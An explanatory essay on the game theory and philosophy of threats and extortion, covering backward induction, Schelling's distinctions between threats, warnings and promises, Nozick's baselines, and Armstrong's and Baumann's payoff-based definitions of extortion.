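# How extortionate threats differ from other threats, and how to respond to each

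## Conditional threats and a simple game for studying them

In game theory and decision theory, a threat is a conditional proposal to make someone worse off unless they do what the proposer demands. A kidnapper who asks for a ransom makes a threat, and so does a government that promises to strike back if a neighbour invades. Roughly, a threat is extortion if carrying it out would not itself benefit the threatener and its only purpose is to win a concession from the target. Philosophers, lawyers and game theorists disagree about exactly where extortion begins and how a target should respond to it. One proposed answer is that the target should refuse extortion, so that nobody profits from attempting it, and treat other threats like any other potential harm, avoiding or reducing them when that is worthwhile.

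### Dangers, announcements and demands

People use the word "threat" more loosely in everyday speech. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), a draft paper in experimental economics, quotes two senses from the Collins English Dictionary. One is a danger that something bad might happen, and the other is a statement by someone that they will hurt you, "especially if you do not do what they want". The second sense covers statements both with and without a demand, a difference that matters a good deal here. That makes three senses: a danger, an announcement of hostile intent, and a conditional demand.

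A threat in the sense of a danger needs no speaker and no intention. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an article on the ethics of threats between states, puts most talk of "security threats" in this category, including the accidental launch of an armed missile and the effect of global warming on violent conflict. Police also tend to use the word this way. For *The policing zeitgeist of ‘threat’, ‘harm’ and ‘risk’ in England and Wales*, Bielak, Horvath and colleagues (2026) asked all 43 forces how they define the term, and one replied that a threat is anything with the potential to cause harm. Of two forces that work together, one defined the threat as the person or circumstance likely to cause damage, while the other defined it as whoever or whatever was in danger.

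In an announcement of hostile intent, the speaker means harm but gives the hearer no way to avert it. When George W. Bush promised to find Osama bin Laden dead or alive, he wasn't asking bin Laden for anything. American constitutional law also uses the word "threat" for statements that make no demand. Schiller's philosophy of language paper *Is that a threat?* cites Justice O'Connor's definition of a "true threat" in *Virginia v. Black* (2003): a serious expression of an intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group.

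In March 2003, Bush told Saddam Hussein that he and his sons had to leave Iraq within 48 hours or face war. This ultimatum named both a harm and a way to avoid it. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* similarly defines a threat as one person telling another that she will intentionally bring about or allow some harm unless the other person does, or refrains from doing, something. The speaker commits herself to a course of action and also directs the hearer to take one.

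The theory concerns conditional demands because they are the only kind of threat in which the harm depends on the target's answer. Someone facing a danger has to predict it and prepare, and someone who hears an announcement of hostile intent has to run or fight. The target of a conditional demand also has to consider what the threatener will do after a refusal, and the threatener has to consider whether the target will refuse.

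Grammar is a poor guide to which sense a speaker intends. In one of Schiller's examples, four friends are choosing a film. Three want *Moonlight*, and the fourth, who wants *La La Land*, says he is going home. He may well have made a threat if buying tickets for *La La Land* would make him stay, but he has only told them his plans if he has just remembered that he left the oven on. A speaker can also merely hint at the harm, as when a man toying with a bottle of vinegar advises a companion to be careful getting up. The intended sense depends on whether the context supplies something the hearer could do, or not do, to avoid the harm.

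Scholars disagree about whether a threatener must also be reluctant to carry out the penalty. The economist Thomas Schelling held that a threatener should visibly prefer not to, since otherwise the target will expect the penalty whatever she does and have no reason to comply. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that people can threaten while secretly hoping for resistance. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* suggests, plausibly, that Schelling's point concerns what the threatener communicates, so feigned reluctance is enough if the target believes it.

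### Alice, Bob and the button

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, a post about when extortion benefits the extortionist, gives a simple example of a threat. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Game theorists draw a situation like this as a tree, in which each fork is a decision by one player and each tip is a possible ending. Alice first decides whether to make the threat. If she doesn't, the game ends. If she does, Bob either pays or refuses. Payment also ends the game (Alice could still press the button afterwards, but that would cost her $500 for nothing). If Bob refuses, Alice decides whether to press the button.

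| How the game ends | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The top and bottom rows are the same because making a threat costs nothing in this example, so an empty threat leaves both players with the $10,000 they started with. This is the default outcome, and "worse off" means worse off than this. Payment moves $1,000 from Bob to Alice and leaves the total at $20,000. Pressing the button destroys $10,500 of their combined money.

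Dufwenberg and colleagues use "threat" mainly for a message, but they note that game theorists have also used it for a harmful choice built into a situation. Here the threat is Alice's message at the first fork of the tree, and pressing the button is the harm it describes. The distinction matters because Alice can send the message without ever pressing the button. The political analyst Daniel Ellsberg described much the same confrontation in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture reprinted as Ellsberg (1968). In his version, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish.

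### Utility and best responses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes game theory as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes with respect to those players' preferences, or utilities. A utility is a number that shows how much a player prefers one outcome to another. Utilities need not track money, but the post assumes that Alice's and Bob's do, dollar for dollar, so the table can also be read as a table of utilities. Only comparisons between the numbers matter, so subtracting 10,000 from every entry changes no decision. The entries become 0 for each player at the default, +1,000 for Alice and −1,000 for Bob if Bob pays, and −500 and −10,000 if Alice presses.

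Under this assumption, the players also value gambles by their average payoff. Suppose Bob thinks there is a probability *p* that Alice will press the button if he refuses. Refusing is then worth 10,000 × (1 − *p*) to him on average, while paying is worth 9,000 for certain, so paying is better whenever *p* is above one in ten. A more realistic Bob, for whom losing everything would be far more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth, would pay at an even lower probability. Alice's threat can therefore work even if Bob thinks she probably won't carry it out.

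A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest utility, given what the other player does. If Bob is certain that Alice will press, his best response is to pay, because he then keeps $9,000 instead of nothing. If he is certain that she won't, his best response is to refuse and keep the whole $10,000.

A player's plan covers every point at which the player might have to decide, including points the game never reaches. When each player's plan is a best response to the other's, the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for studying such pairs: if everyone believed any other prediction, at least one player would do better by departing from it.

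Alice and Bob's game has Nash equilibria with different outcomes. In one, Alice plans to threaten and to press if Bob refuses, and Bob plans to pay. Alice gets $11,000, her highest possible payoff, and Bob would fall from $9,000 to nothing if he alone switched to refusing. In another, Alice plans to threaten but not to press, and Bob plans to refuse. Both end with $10,000. Bob would lose $1,000 by switching to paying, and Alice would lose $500 by switching to pressing. The definition of a Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect the equilibrium where extortion succeeds over the one where it fails.

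### Why a refused Alice would not press

The weakness of the successful extortion is that it depends on Alice's plan to press the button, which she never has to carry out because Bob pays, so she loses nothing by having it. *Subgame Perfection*, a reference article, traces this problem to the Nash definition, which treats strategies as complete plans made before play begins and so ignores the order in which the players move. Bob can consider what Alice would want to do once he has refused, instead of responding to the plan she made beforehand.

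Backward induction is the method for answering questions of that kind. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* explains that a player works out what would happen in the final stage of the game, then reasons back, stage by stage, to the beginning. The method takes three steps on this tree.

1. At the last fork Bob has refused, and Alice chooses between $9,500 if she presses and $10,000 if she doesn't. She doesn't press.
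2. At the middle fork Bob can foresee this. He chooses between $9,000 if he pays and $10,000 if he refuses, so he refuses.
3. At the first fork Alice can foresee Bob's refusal. She will have $10,000 whether she threatens or keeps quiet, so she has nothing to gain from the threat.

Strictly speaking, Alice is indifferent at the third step between making the threat and staying silent. Any small downside to making the threat, such as a slight risk of arrest, would make her prefer to stay silent.

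The pairs of plans that survive this procedure are subgame perfect. A subgame is the part of the tree that begins at one fork and runs to the end. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans are best responses to each other in every subgame, whether or not play gets there. Alice's plan to press fails this requirement at the last fork. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea. The University of Bonn's page *Prof. em. Dr. Dr. h. c. mult. Reinhard Selten* credits his 1965 and 1975 papers with drastically reducing the set of Nash equilibria by excluding threats that are not credible. A credible threat is one that the threatener would carry out if refused.

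The result doesn't depend on the particular sums. Alice would still not press the button if pressing it cost her one dollar instead of $500, or if it destroyed a million dollars of Bob's. Myerson argues more generally that if a threat is valuable to a player only because it influences someone else's choice, there is no general reason to expect the player to carry it out once that choice has been made. Ellsberg likewise considered threats inherently implausible because carrying one out usually leaves the threatener worse off.

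This conclusion depends on Alice playing once, on Bob knowing her payoffs, and on her caring only about her own money. Real extortionists sometimes carry out their threats, and advance commitments or a reputation to protect can give them reason to. Even in a single play, the payoffs in the table may omit something Alice cares about. Dufwenberg and colleagues study a game in which one player can share $20, keeping $7 and leaving $13 for the other, or grab $17 and leave $3. After a grab, the second player can accept the $3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing. If the players care only about money, backward induction predicts a grab followed by acceptance. But a second player who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 may be angry enough to give up the $3. Dufwenberg and colleagues report that, in the laboratory, threats sent before play changed what people expected, led to more of this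 punishment, and deterred grabbing. Backward induction still applies to angry players, but it has to use their actual utilities, which may include more than money.

### What the tree leaves open

The sharing game also shows that the tree reveals little about extortion. The second player's threat is meant to deter a grab, while Alice's is meant to take money that Bob already has. Most people would judge the two quite differently. Yet if the players care only about money, backward induction rules out both threats for the same reason, which is that punishing costs the punisher money and comes too late to change anything. The payoffs alone don't distinguish extortion from ordinary commerce either. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, another post on the subject, observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Alice and Bob are both better off if Bob pays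 than if Alice presses the button, much as a buyer and seller are both better off with a sale than without one.

Accounts differ on what makes Alice's threat extortion. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a forum post about the heuristic "don't respond to blackmail", asks whether "blackmail" names a basic concept of decision theory or only a class of situations that people have learned to resent. Other accounts define extortion by comparing the threatened harm with a default outcome, or by what Alice would have done if threats had been impossible.

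The other question is whether Bob should treat her threat differently from one that isn't extortion. If Alice certainly won't press, he can refuse without any special principle. The case is harder if he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she will. Refusing is then worth $8,000 to him on average, and paying is worth $9,000. If a river had the same chance of sweeping away his savings, and $1,000 of sandbags would certainly save them, he would buy the sandbags and nobody would think him weak. But the river's chance of flooding doesn't depend on what Bob is known to pay for, whereas Alice made her threat because she thought he might pay. The dispute over responding to extortion is about whether this difference gives him a reason to refuse her the $1,000 he would spend on sandbags, and how strong that reason is.

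## How threats differ from offers, promises and warnings

Alice could have made her demand to Bob sound like an offer ("Send me $1,000 and your savings are safe") or a warning ("You should know what happens to people who don't pay me"). Rewording the demand doesn't change the tree, so wording can't distinguish a threat from an offer or a warning. Game theorists have mostly looked for the difference in what the speaker would want to do after a refusal, while philosophers have mostly looked for it in how a refusal would leave the target compared with some baseline.

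### Warnings

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) defines a threat partly by the threatener's reluctance to carry it out. Suppose a man threatens to blow up himself and his companion unless she closes the window. She knows he would rather sit in a draught, so she will ignore him unless he has somehow left himself no choice. A threat therefore needs a commitment, or at least the appearance of one.

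Some commitments are not threats. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller can believe him when he says he won't. The buyer has committed to a maximum price whatever the seller does, whereas a threatener commits to a response that depends on what the target does, and hopes never to have to carry it out.

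This definition doesn't require the harm to fall more heavily on the target. The game theorists Luce and Raiffa had suggested that it should, with the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me", but Schelling disagreed. A man who wants the last slice of toast might threaten to throw his scrambled eggs over his companion's new suit, or to blow his own brains out over it. Either way, the companion's answer depends on whether she thinks he has arranged things so that he will have to carry out the threat.

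Schelling prefers to call a statement a warning if the speaker would want to carry out the response anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser she will call the police is warning him, since she would have good reason to call them if he stayed. Telling him she will shoot him is a threat. Schelling wants separate words because a warning can only inform. Either the trespasser already knew what she would do, and the warning is superfluous, or he learns something true that helps them both avoid an outcome neither wants.

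Alice's demand is a threat by this test because pressing the button would cost her $500. If pressing it paid her $500 instead, she would press it whether or not she could talk to Bob. Telling him that she was going to press it would then be a warning, even if she added that $1,000 would change her mind. The warning still wouldn't be respectable, because she would be ready to ruin Bob for $500. He could also no longer expect her to back down if he refused.

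The test is harder to apply when the threatener has already committed herself. Suppose Alice wires the button to go off at noon unless $1,000 has reached her account, and only then writes to Bob. Her letter truthfully tells him what will happen. Schelling accepts that a message sent after the commitment is in effect a warning, because the commitment has already changed the real incentives. The letter alone looks like the householder's remark about the police, so we have to consider why Alice wired the button to see the extortion.

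Under Robert Nozick's definition in "Coercion" (1969), a threatener decides on the harmful response at least partly because it makes refusing worse for the target. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) gives the example of an employer who announces that she will close the business if her workers elect a union. She makes a threat if she would rather stay open but has committed herself to closing in order to deter them, or if she doesn't care either way and announces the closure to deter them. She gives a warning if she would prefer to close and speaks only to inform the workers.

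The disputed case is an employer who would prefer to close but announces it because she hopes to sway the vote. By Nozick's reasoning this is a warning, because she announces the closure to influence the workers but didn't plan the closure for that purpose. The handout compares her to a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. The teacher hopes to change the student's behaviour, but would fail him anyway if he did no work. Critics can reply that a statement made to influence someone is too close to a threat for the distinction to be stable. The distinction still has practical importance for the workers, at least, because their resolve might change the employer's mind if the closure is a bluff or a tactic, but not if she would prefer to close.

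### Promises

A threat often needs a promise to go with it. A robber who holds a hostage for money has to convince the victim's family that he will return the hostage once he is paid, without exposing himself to capture. Schelling makes the same point about spies, who won't come forward under the threat of a relentless hunt unless the authorities also promise immunity to those who do.

Schelling uses a small game in which the target moves first to show the problem with defining a promise as a commitment that the other party welcomes. The payoffs are below, with ordinary words in place of his letters.

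| Target's choice | Threatener's response | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Spare | 2 | 5 |
| Refuse | Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Comply | Spare | 4 | 4 |
| Comply | Harm | 5 | 0 |

If neither party can make commitments, the target refuses, and the threatener then does better by sparing the target, who gets 5. If the threatener commits only to harming the target after a refusal, the target gets 1 by refusing and 0 by complying, because the threatener would still prefer to do harm after compliance. The target therefore still refuses. The threat succeeds only if the threatener also promises to spare a target who complies, because the target then gets 4 by complying and 1 by refusing.

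Once a target has complied, he benefits from the promise because it leaves him with 4 instead of nothing. But he would have been better off if the threatener had been unable to make promises, because he would then have refused and kept 5.

Schelling therefore suggests that a promise might be better defined as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as he chooses. He sees difficulties with this definition too. If the target could renounce the promise before the threatener committed himself, he could deter the threat by doing so. Schelling eventually treats "threat" and "promise" as names for two aspects of one tactic, in which a player commits himself to one response if the other party makes one choice and a different response if he makes the other.

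If Alice makes only one demand, she doesn't need to promise Bob anything, because she has no reason to press the button once he has paid. But she might well demand another $1,000 the next day. Bob would be more willing to make the first payment if he believed she would never ask again, but an extortionist has few ways to make such a promise believable.

### Offers and the baseline

Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Nozick's article as still the most important modern contribution to the subject. On Nozick's account, a threat would make someone worse off for refusing, whereas an offer would make them better off for agreeing. The difficulty is in deciding what "better" and "worse" are measured against. Nozick's baseline is the normal course of events, so he compares the consequences the speaker attaches to an act with those the act would have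 had in that normal course.

Strong pressure alone doesn't make a proposal a threat. We still need a baseline to judge whether refusing leaves the person worse off. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* points out that the owner of a first edition of *On Liberty* can charge a high price to a collector who feels his life is incomplete without it. The collector may find the offer very hard to refuse, but refusing leaves him where he was. The handout *Coercion* describes Nozick's case of a man who says he will turn off his hearing aid if the other person says another word. The other person may well stop talking, since there is no point in continuing. Nozick doesn't count this as coercion, because talking to a man who can't hear leaves the speaker no worse off than staying silent.

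A customary arrangement can serve as the baseline. In another of Nozick's examples, an addict's regular dealer says he will supply the usual drugs only if the addict beats somebody up. Nozick thinks the dealer is both threatening to withhold the usual supply and offering drugs in return for a beating, which would not normally get the addict any. Without the regular arrangement, the dealer would only be making an offer.

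Custom doesn't always settle the matter. The handout *Coercion* gives the counterexample of a shop that has sold bread at 10 lira for a year and then raises the price by much more than inflation. The new price may be unfair, but it is hardly a threat. Nozick's account seems to need some reason beyond habit why the addict can treat the old terms as his baseline and the customer can't. Parties to pay disputes and political negotiations similarly disagree about which default applies.

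### The slave and the drowning man

Nozick distinguished between what people would normally expect to happen and what morality requires as baselines for identifying threats. A mugger's "your money or your life" is a threat by either baseline, because a person walking home neither expects nor deserves to be shot for keeping his wallet.

Whether a proposal counts as an offer or a threat can depend on whether we compare it with what normally happens or with what morality requires. Kiener quotes Nozick's example of an owner who beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if, and only if, the slave does a task now. Compared with what normally happens, refusing leaves the slave no worse off and doing the task spares him a beating, so the owner has made an offer. But morality requires that the owner not beat him, or own him at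 all. Compared with that, the owner is proposing to harm him unless he obeys, which is a threat.

The drowning man is a harder case because people disagree about what a rescuer owes him. Suppose a woman in a boat says she will pull him out only if he pays her. By the expected baseline, this is a threat if people there normally rescue strangers for nothing, since she would be withholding help he could expect, but an offer if they normally row past. If she has a duty to rescue anyone she can safely reach, her proposal is a threat by the moral baseline in either place, so the two baselines give different results only where people normally row past. If instead the water is so dangerous that nobody has a duty to attempt a rescue, but the local boatmen always do so for nothing, her demand is a threat by the expected baseline and an offer by the moral one.

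Where the baselines disagree, Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten daily, so the moral baseline applies and the owner has threatened him. A drowning man would rather be rescued for free, and it makes no difference to him whether custom or duty is the reason, so his rescuer's demand is a threat in both of the cases where the baselines disagree. In general, a proposal counts as a threat under this rule if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he would be under at least one of the baselines.

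Nozick's rule favours targets, but it makes the answer depend on their wishes. Kiener reports that Daniel Lyons criticised Nozick for relying on the recipient's subjective preference. The same words would count as an offer to a slave who had come to prefer his master's routine. The handout *Coercion* would keep the baseline morally neutral and call the owner's proposal an immoral offer. Einer Elhauge, a law professor, criticises both Nozick and Schelling, and asks instead what the speaker would have done if threats had been impossible.

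### Moral baselines and the charge of circularity

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer relies on the moral baseline much more heavily than Nozick did. In his theory, a proposal coerces someone only if it is wrongful and the target is morally entitled to give in to it. Kiener illustrates the second condition with someone who threatens to trample a woman's flowers unless she kills a third person. The threat is wrongful, but she isn't entitled to kill anyone to save her flowers, so she couldn't claim that she was coerced into it. If the threat were to cut off her arm unless she damaged a car, she might well be entitled to damage the car. According to *Notes to Coercion*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer considered several baselines useful, with the choice depending on what is at issue.

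Courts have reasoned in a similar way. *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (White, 2017) cites the case of Hayes, whom a Kentucky prosecutor had charged with forgery. The prosecutor offered him five years in prison for a guilty plea and threatened, if he refused, to charge him also under a habitual-criminal law that carried a life sentence. The Supreme Court held that the threat was constitutionally permissible because the prosecutor was allowed to seek the further charge anyway. The pressure on Hayes was severe, but by this reasoning he had no claim to a baseline on which he faced only the forgery charge.

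David Zimmerman's account uses a non-moral baseline. According to Kiener, Zimmerman held that a threat coerces when the speaker proposes to make the target worse off than they would be in the normally expected course of events. On this account, a mugger with a gun coerces his victim, and a police officer who tells an armed man to drop his weapon or be shot also coerces him, whether or not the officer is justified.

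Zimmerman also held that an offer can coerce if the person making it actively prevents the other from being in a better position. His example is an employer who offers badly paid work while stopping the worker from looking for a job elsewhere. By that rule, the slave owner coerces the slave even if his proposal is an offer, because he keeps the slave where he can be beaten. Joel Feinberg went further and held that an offer can coerce even if the person making it played no part in causing the other's predicament. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for treatment that would save a poor woman's child, on the condition that she sleep with him.

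Kiener lists circularity among the faults that critics find in moralised accounts of coercion. People often want to say that a threat is wrong because it is coercive. But if "coercive" already means applying pressure wrongfully, that explanation is circular, because we would have to know the threat was wrong before we could call it coercive.

The natural reply is that we can judge the threatened act morally without mentioning coercion. Shooting a man who keeps his own wallet violates his right to life whether or not anyone warned him beforehand. When White links the wrongness of a threat to the wrongness of the threatened act, he specifies that the act must be "independently" wrong, meaning wrong for some reason other than that it carries out a wrongful threat. The reply also distinguishes between threats of the same harm. An employer may threaten to fire someone for neglecting her work,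 or for refusing to sleep with him. Firing her for neglect is usually permissible and firing her for refusing sex isn't, so only the second threat counts as coercive on this view.

The reply is less convincing for blackmail. Reporting a crime to the police is normally permissible, even admirable. Kiener notes that some moralised accounts still condemn threatening to report someone's crimes unless he enrols in a clinical trial, because the report and the demand are unduly connected. To avoid circularity, these accounts need to explain what makes the connection undue without calling it coercive. Proponents of non-moralised accounts often admit that they can't directly explain when coercion invalidates consent or excuses wrongdoing, and that the explanation may need a value judgement after all.

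### Threats as moves in a game

Schiller treats threatening as a speech act, an action performed by speaking, like promising or ordering. In a conditional threat, such as "Scream and I'll shoot", the speaker states both the harm and the conduct that would trigger it. In a categorical threat, such as "I'll kill you", he states only the harm. In a covert threat, he merely hints that he would do the harm, as when a parent who doesn't want to go to the cinema tells a child that there might not be time for ice cream if they go. Hinting lets the speaker deny having made a threat.

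Schiller models threats, offers, promises and warnings as attempts to move the hearer into a different game. In his example, Biggs is standing over the last slice of pizza, and Wedge is across the room. Taking the slice is worth 5 to Biggs. If he leaves it, he gets 0 and Wedge gets 3, so he will take it. Wedge then says she will punch him if he does. In the game she describes, taking the slice always leads to the punch, which is worth −10 to Biggs, so he does better to leave it. Schiller calls a player in a game like this "under threat". On his account, someone who makes a threat is trying to get the other player to accept that he is in such a game.

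Alice does the same to Bob by presenting him with a game tree that leaves out the branch where he refuses and she does nothing. Bob can restore that branch by backward induction. In Schiller's account, the speaker tries to make the hearer accept the new subgame, so Alice has threatened Bob even if he sees through it. Schelling was more interested in how a threatener could actually remove the branch, or appear to.

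Schiller also uses the model to distinguish warnings from threats. If a bystander, Luke, tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him for taking the slice, Biggs gets the same information as he would from Wedge. But Luke has no control over the punch, so he can only inform Biggs about the game Biggs is already in, whereas Wedge can change the game. Someone who shouts to a friend that a rope bridge won't hold them both is also giving a warning, because they are giving information about the world.

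People sometimes warn others about their own future conduct. In a variant that Schiller calls "Sinister Rope Bridge", the speaker believes that he will push the other person off if she tries to cross, and tells her so. Schiller admits that the line between informing her and threatening her may be blurred here. When he informally asked people whether a sign saying that trespassers will be shot was a threat or a warning, opinions were mixed. Under Schelling's test, the answer depends on whether the landowner would want to shoot a trespasser who ignored the sign.

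### What is wrong with a coercive threat, and whether to give in

In White's opening example, Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or he'll be sorry. Brown stays away, so Green never has to hurt him. Most people would still say she has wronged him, but it is hard to say how. One familiar answer is that Brown's choice wasn't free. White thinks this risks being a tautology, because our main reason for calling the choice unfree may be that Green coerced him. Another answer is that she got him to do something he had no independent reason to do. White thinks neither answer explains why it should matter whether the threatened act is itself wrong.

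Whether the threatened act would itself be wrong clearly matters in some cases. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't hand in his reports by the end of the day, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres. A private detective can refuse to look for stolen jewels unless the owner pays him $1,000, whereas a police detective who made the same demand would be threatening to neglect his duty. White concludes from such pairs that if it would be wrong to do something, there is a presumption against threatening to do it.

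He doesn't accept the converse, that a threat to do something permissible is always acceptable. Blackmail is one exception. Another is an author's threat to destroy the only copy of his book manuscript unless someone goes out with him. The author may destroy his manuscript, but it is wrong of him to use it this way.

White argues that a coercive threat shifts responsibility onto the wrong person. Green already has a duty not to beat Brown up. After her threat, whether she beats him up depends on where he goes, and it becomes his job to make sure she doesn't. White hopes to explain the exceptions by arguing that there are other ways to push responsibility onto someone who shouldn't have to bear it. The author, for instance, makes another person responsible for whether his career survives.

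This gives Brown a grievance against Green, but it doesn't settle whether he should go to Malibu. How wrongful a threat is can be a poor guide to how much the target stands to lose. The employee in White's example would rather have his tyres slashed than lose his job, so he has more to fear from the permissible threat. Wertheimer's second condition is closer to the target's decision, but a target can be entitled to give in and still be making a mistake by doing so. Schelling's test shows whether the threatener would be reluctant to act, and so whether to look for a commitment. It doesn't show how likely she is to carry out the threat, or whether it is worth meeting her demand to avoid that risk.

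The slave's case illustrates this most clearly. Whether we call his owner's proposal an offer or a threat, he will be spared tomorrow's beating if he does the task and beaten if he doesn't. It may be sensible for him to do the task if it is light enough, but he also has to consider whether the owner, having found that this works, will demand a heavier task for sparing him the next beating.

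## Defining extortion by payoffs and a default outcome

Nozick and Wertheimer allowed morality to help set the baseline, so people who disagree about what one person owes another can also disagree about who is threatening whom. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written forum posts on extortion, tries to define it without moral terms. His definition uses only each party's preferences among the possible outcomes of a game like Alice and Bob's, and a label marking one outcome as the default.

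### Armstrong's conditions

Armstrong's conditions for extortion are as follows.

1. Surrender is the best outcome for the threatener. Otherwise the threat would have no point.
2. Surrender is worse for the target than the default.
3. Carrying out the threat is worse for the threatener than backing down, and also worse than the default.
4. Carrying out the threat is worse for the target than the default.

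Alice's threat meets all the conditions. Payment is the best outcome for her and leaves Bob $1,000 worse off than the default. Pressing the button would leave both of them worse off than the default, and she could avoid her own loss by backing down. If she would profit from pressing it, her threat would fail the third condition, and Schelling would call it a warning.

Suppose a woman is selling a car that is worth $6,000 to her and $10,000 to the buyer, and they have been discussing a price of $8,000. The buyer then says he will leave unless she sells it for $7,000, though he would rather pay $8,000 than go home without the car. The table shows what each of them gains compared with no sale.

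| How the negotiation ends | Buyer gains | Seller gains |
|---|---|---|
| Seller accepts $7,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Seller refuses, buyer leaves | $0 | $0 |
| Seller refuses, buyer backs down and pays $8,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Whether this is extortion depends on which ending is the default.

| Condition | If the default is no deal | If the default is a sale at $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender is best for the buyer | Yes | Yes |
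| Surrender is worse for the seller than the default | No, she gains $1,000 | Yes, she loses $1,000 |
| Leaving is worse for the buyer than backing down and than the default | Worse than backing down, but the same as the default | Yes, worse than both |
| Leaving is worse for the seller than the default | No, it is the default | Yes, she loses $2,000 |

The buyer's words, his reluctance to leave and everybody's payoffs are the same in both columns. If the buyer and seller had already shaken hands on $8,000, many people would treat the sale as the default and think badly of the buyer. If $8,000 had only come up in conversation, they would probably call it haggling.

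Armstrong relies on the last condition to separate extortion from trade. He sees a trade negotiation as a series of threats from both sides, since each offer carries an implicit threat to leave if the other party refuses. But comparing surrender with the default already mostly separates the two. A target who knows the payoffs will give in only if she prefers surrender to having the threat carried out. If she also prefers the default to surrender, she must prefer the default to having the threat carried out, which is the last condition. A threat that failed only that condition could therefore never succeed against her, so whether a threat worth making counts as extortion depends almost entirely on which outcome we choose as the default.

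### The same payoffs as a bargain

Economists model negotiations like the car sale using a standard approach that goes back to John Nash. *Information Bargaining* (2025) defines a two-player bargaining game as a set of possible agreements and a disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs the players get if they fail to agree. At least one agreement must be better for both players than the disagreement point, and either player can refuse to agree. In the car sale, the disagreement point is zero for each player, and any price between $6,000 and $10,000 is better for both.

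Alice and Bob also fit this model if we treat the pressed button as the disagreement point, where Alice gets −$500 and Bob gets −$10,000. Compared with that outcome, a payment of $1,000 leaves Alice $1,500 better off and Bob $9,000 better off. Together they save the $10,500 that pressing the button would have destroyed, and the payment determines how they divide it, much as the price of the car divides the $4,000 that the sale creates. This is the sense in which *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares extortion with bargaining over gains from trade.

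The two cases look alike only if we consider just the agreements and the disagreement point. When the car sale falls through, both parties are where they would have been if they had never met, but when Bob refuses and Alice presses, he is far worse off than that. The bargaining model doesn't represent the situation before the threat separately, because it assumes that players who fail to agree end up where they would otherwise have been. Armstrong adds that situation as the default. On his account, extortion requires a default that the target prefers to both surrendering and the disagreement point.

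### Trade, extortion and retaliation

Tobias Baumann, who wrote *Factors of extortion scenarios*, uses a default to define three kinds of interaction.

- In a positive-sum trade, the agents change their actions in a way that makes both better off than the default.
- In extortion, one agent threatens an action that would make the other worse off than the default unless it gets resources, such as money or time. Carrying out the threat usually hurts the threatener as well, or at least doesn't help.
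- Retaliation also hurts both agents, but it is a response to something uncooperative or harmful that the other one did.

Baumann's definition of extortion is slightly wider than Armstrong's. If pressing the button after a refusal made no difference to Alice, Baumann would still count her demand as extortion. Armstrong would not, because he requires pressing it to be worse for her.

He also tentatively proposes finding the default by asking what each party would have done if it were only maximizing its own utility. This works for Alice, who has no reason of her own to spend $500 on ruining Bob. If the car buyer could get an equally good car elsewhere for $7,500, he would leave at a price of $8,000 for his own sake, and his threat to leave wouldn't push the seller below the default. Without that alternative, leaving would hurt him and serve only to bring her price down, so on this test his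 bluff looks like extortion. That seems harsh on an ordinary haggler, since pretending to be readier to leave than one is must be among the most common moves in any market.

The test also has a gap. If Alice expects Bob to pay, she maximizes her utility by threatening him, so the threat would be part of the default. Baumann presumably means the default to be what Alice would do if she had no hope of influencing Bob's choice. That reading is close to the tests that compare worlds with and without threats.

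Retaliation is harder to separate from extortion than the definitions suggest. Suppose that in the sharing game Dufwenberg and colleagues studied, the second player threatens to punish a grab, and both players care only about money. A first player looking after his own interests would grab, so on Baumann's test the default is $17 for him and $3 for her. Sharing is then the best outcome for her and leaves him $10 below the default. Punishing costs her $3 and him $17. All of Armstrong's conditions hold, so the threat is extortion, even though most people would regard it as fair. If the default is instead an equal or generous split that a decent player would make anyway, sharing doesn't push him below it, and the same threat is only a deterrent.

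Baumann can reply that she is retaliating, because she punishes only a harmful act. But calling the grab harmful requires a baseline. It leaves her with $3 when she might have had $13, and whether that harms her depends on whether she could expect him to share.

Baumann gives an example with the same difficulty, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. A pure egoist wouldn't help by default, so the state is threatening to make him worse off than his default unless he does. Baumann accepts that this is technically extortion, but adds that it could also be read as a trade. He thinks people see the law as legitimate because the average person gains from it. More generally, he suspects that the moral difference between extortion and retaliation is practical, because most agents would be better off if extortion didn't exist, whereas the possibility of retaliation helps keep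 people cooperating. This may well explain why people condemn extortion and tolerate retaliation, but it is a judgement about whole practices, and someone who receives a demand still has to work out which of the two it is.

### Disputed defaults

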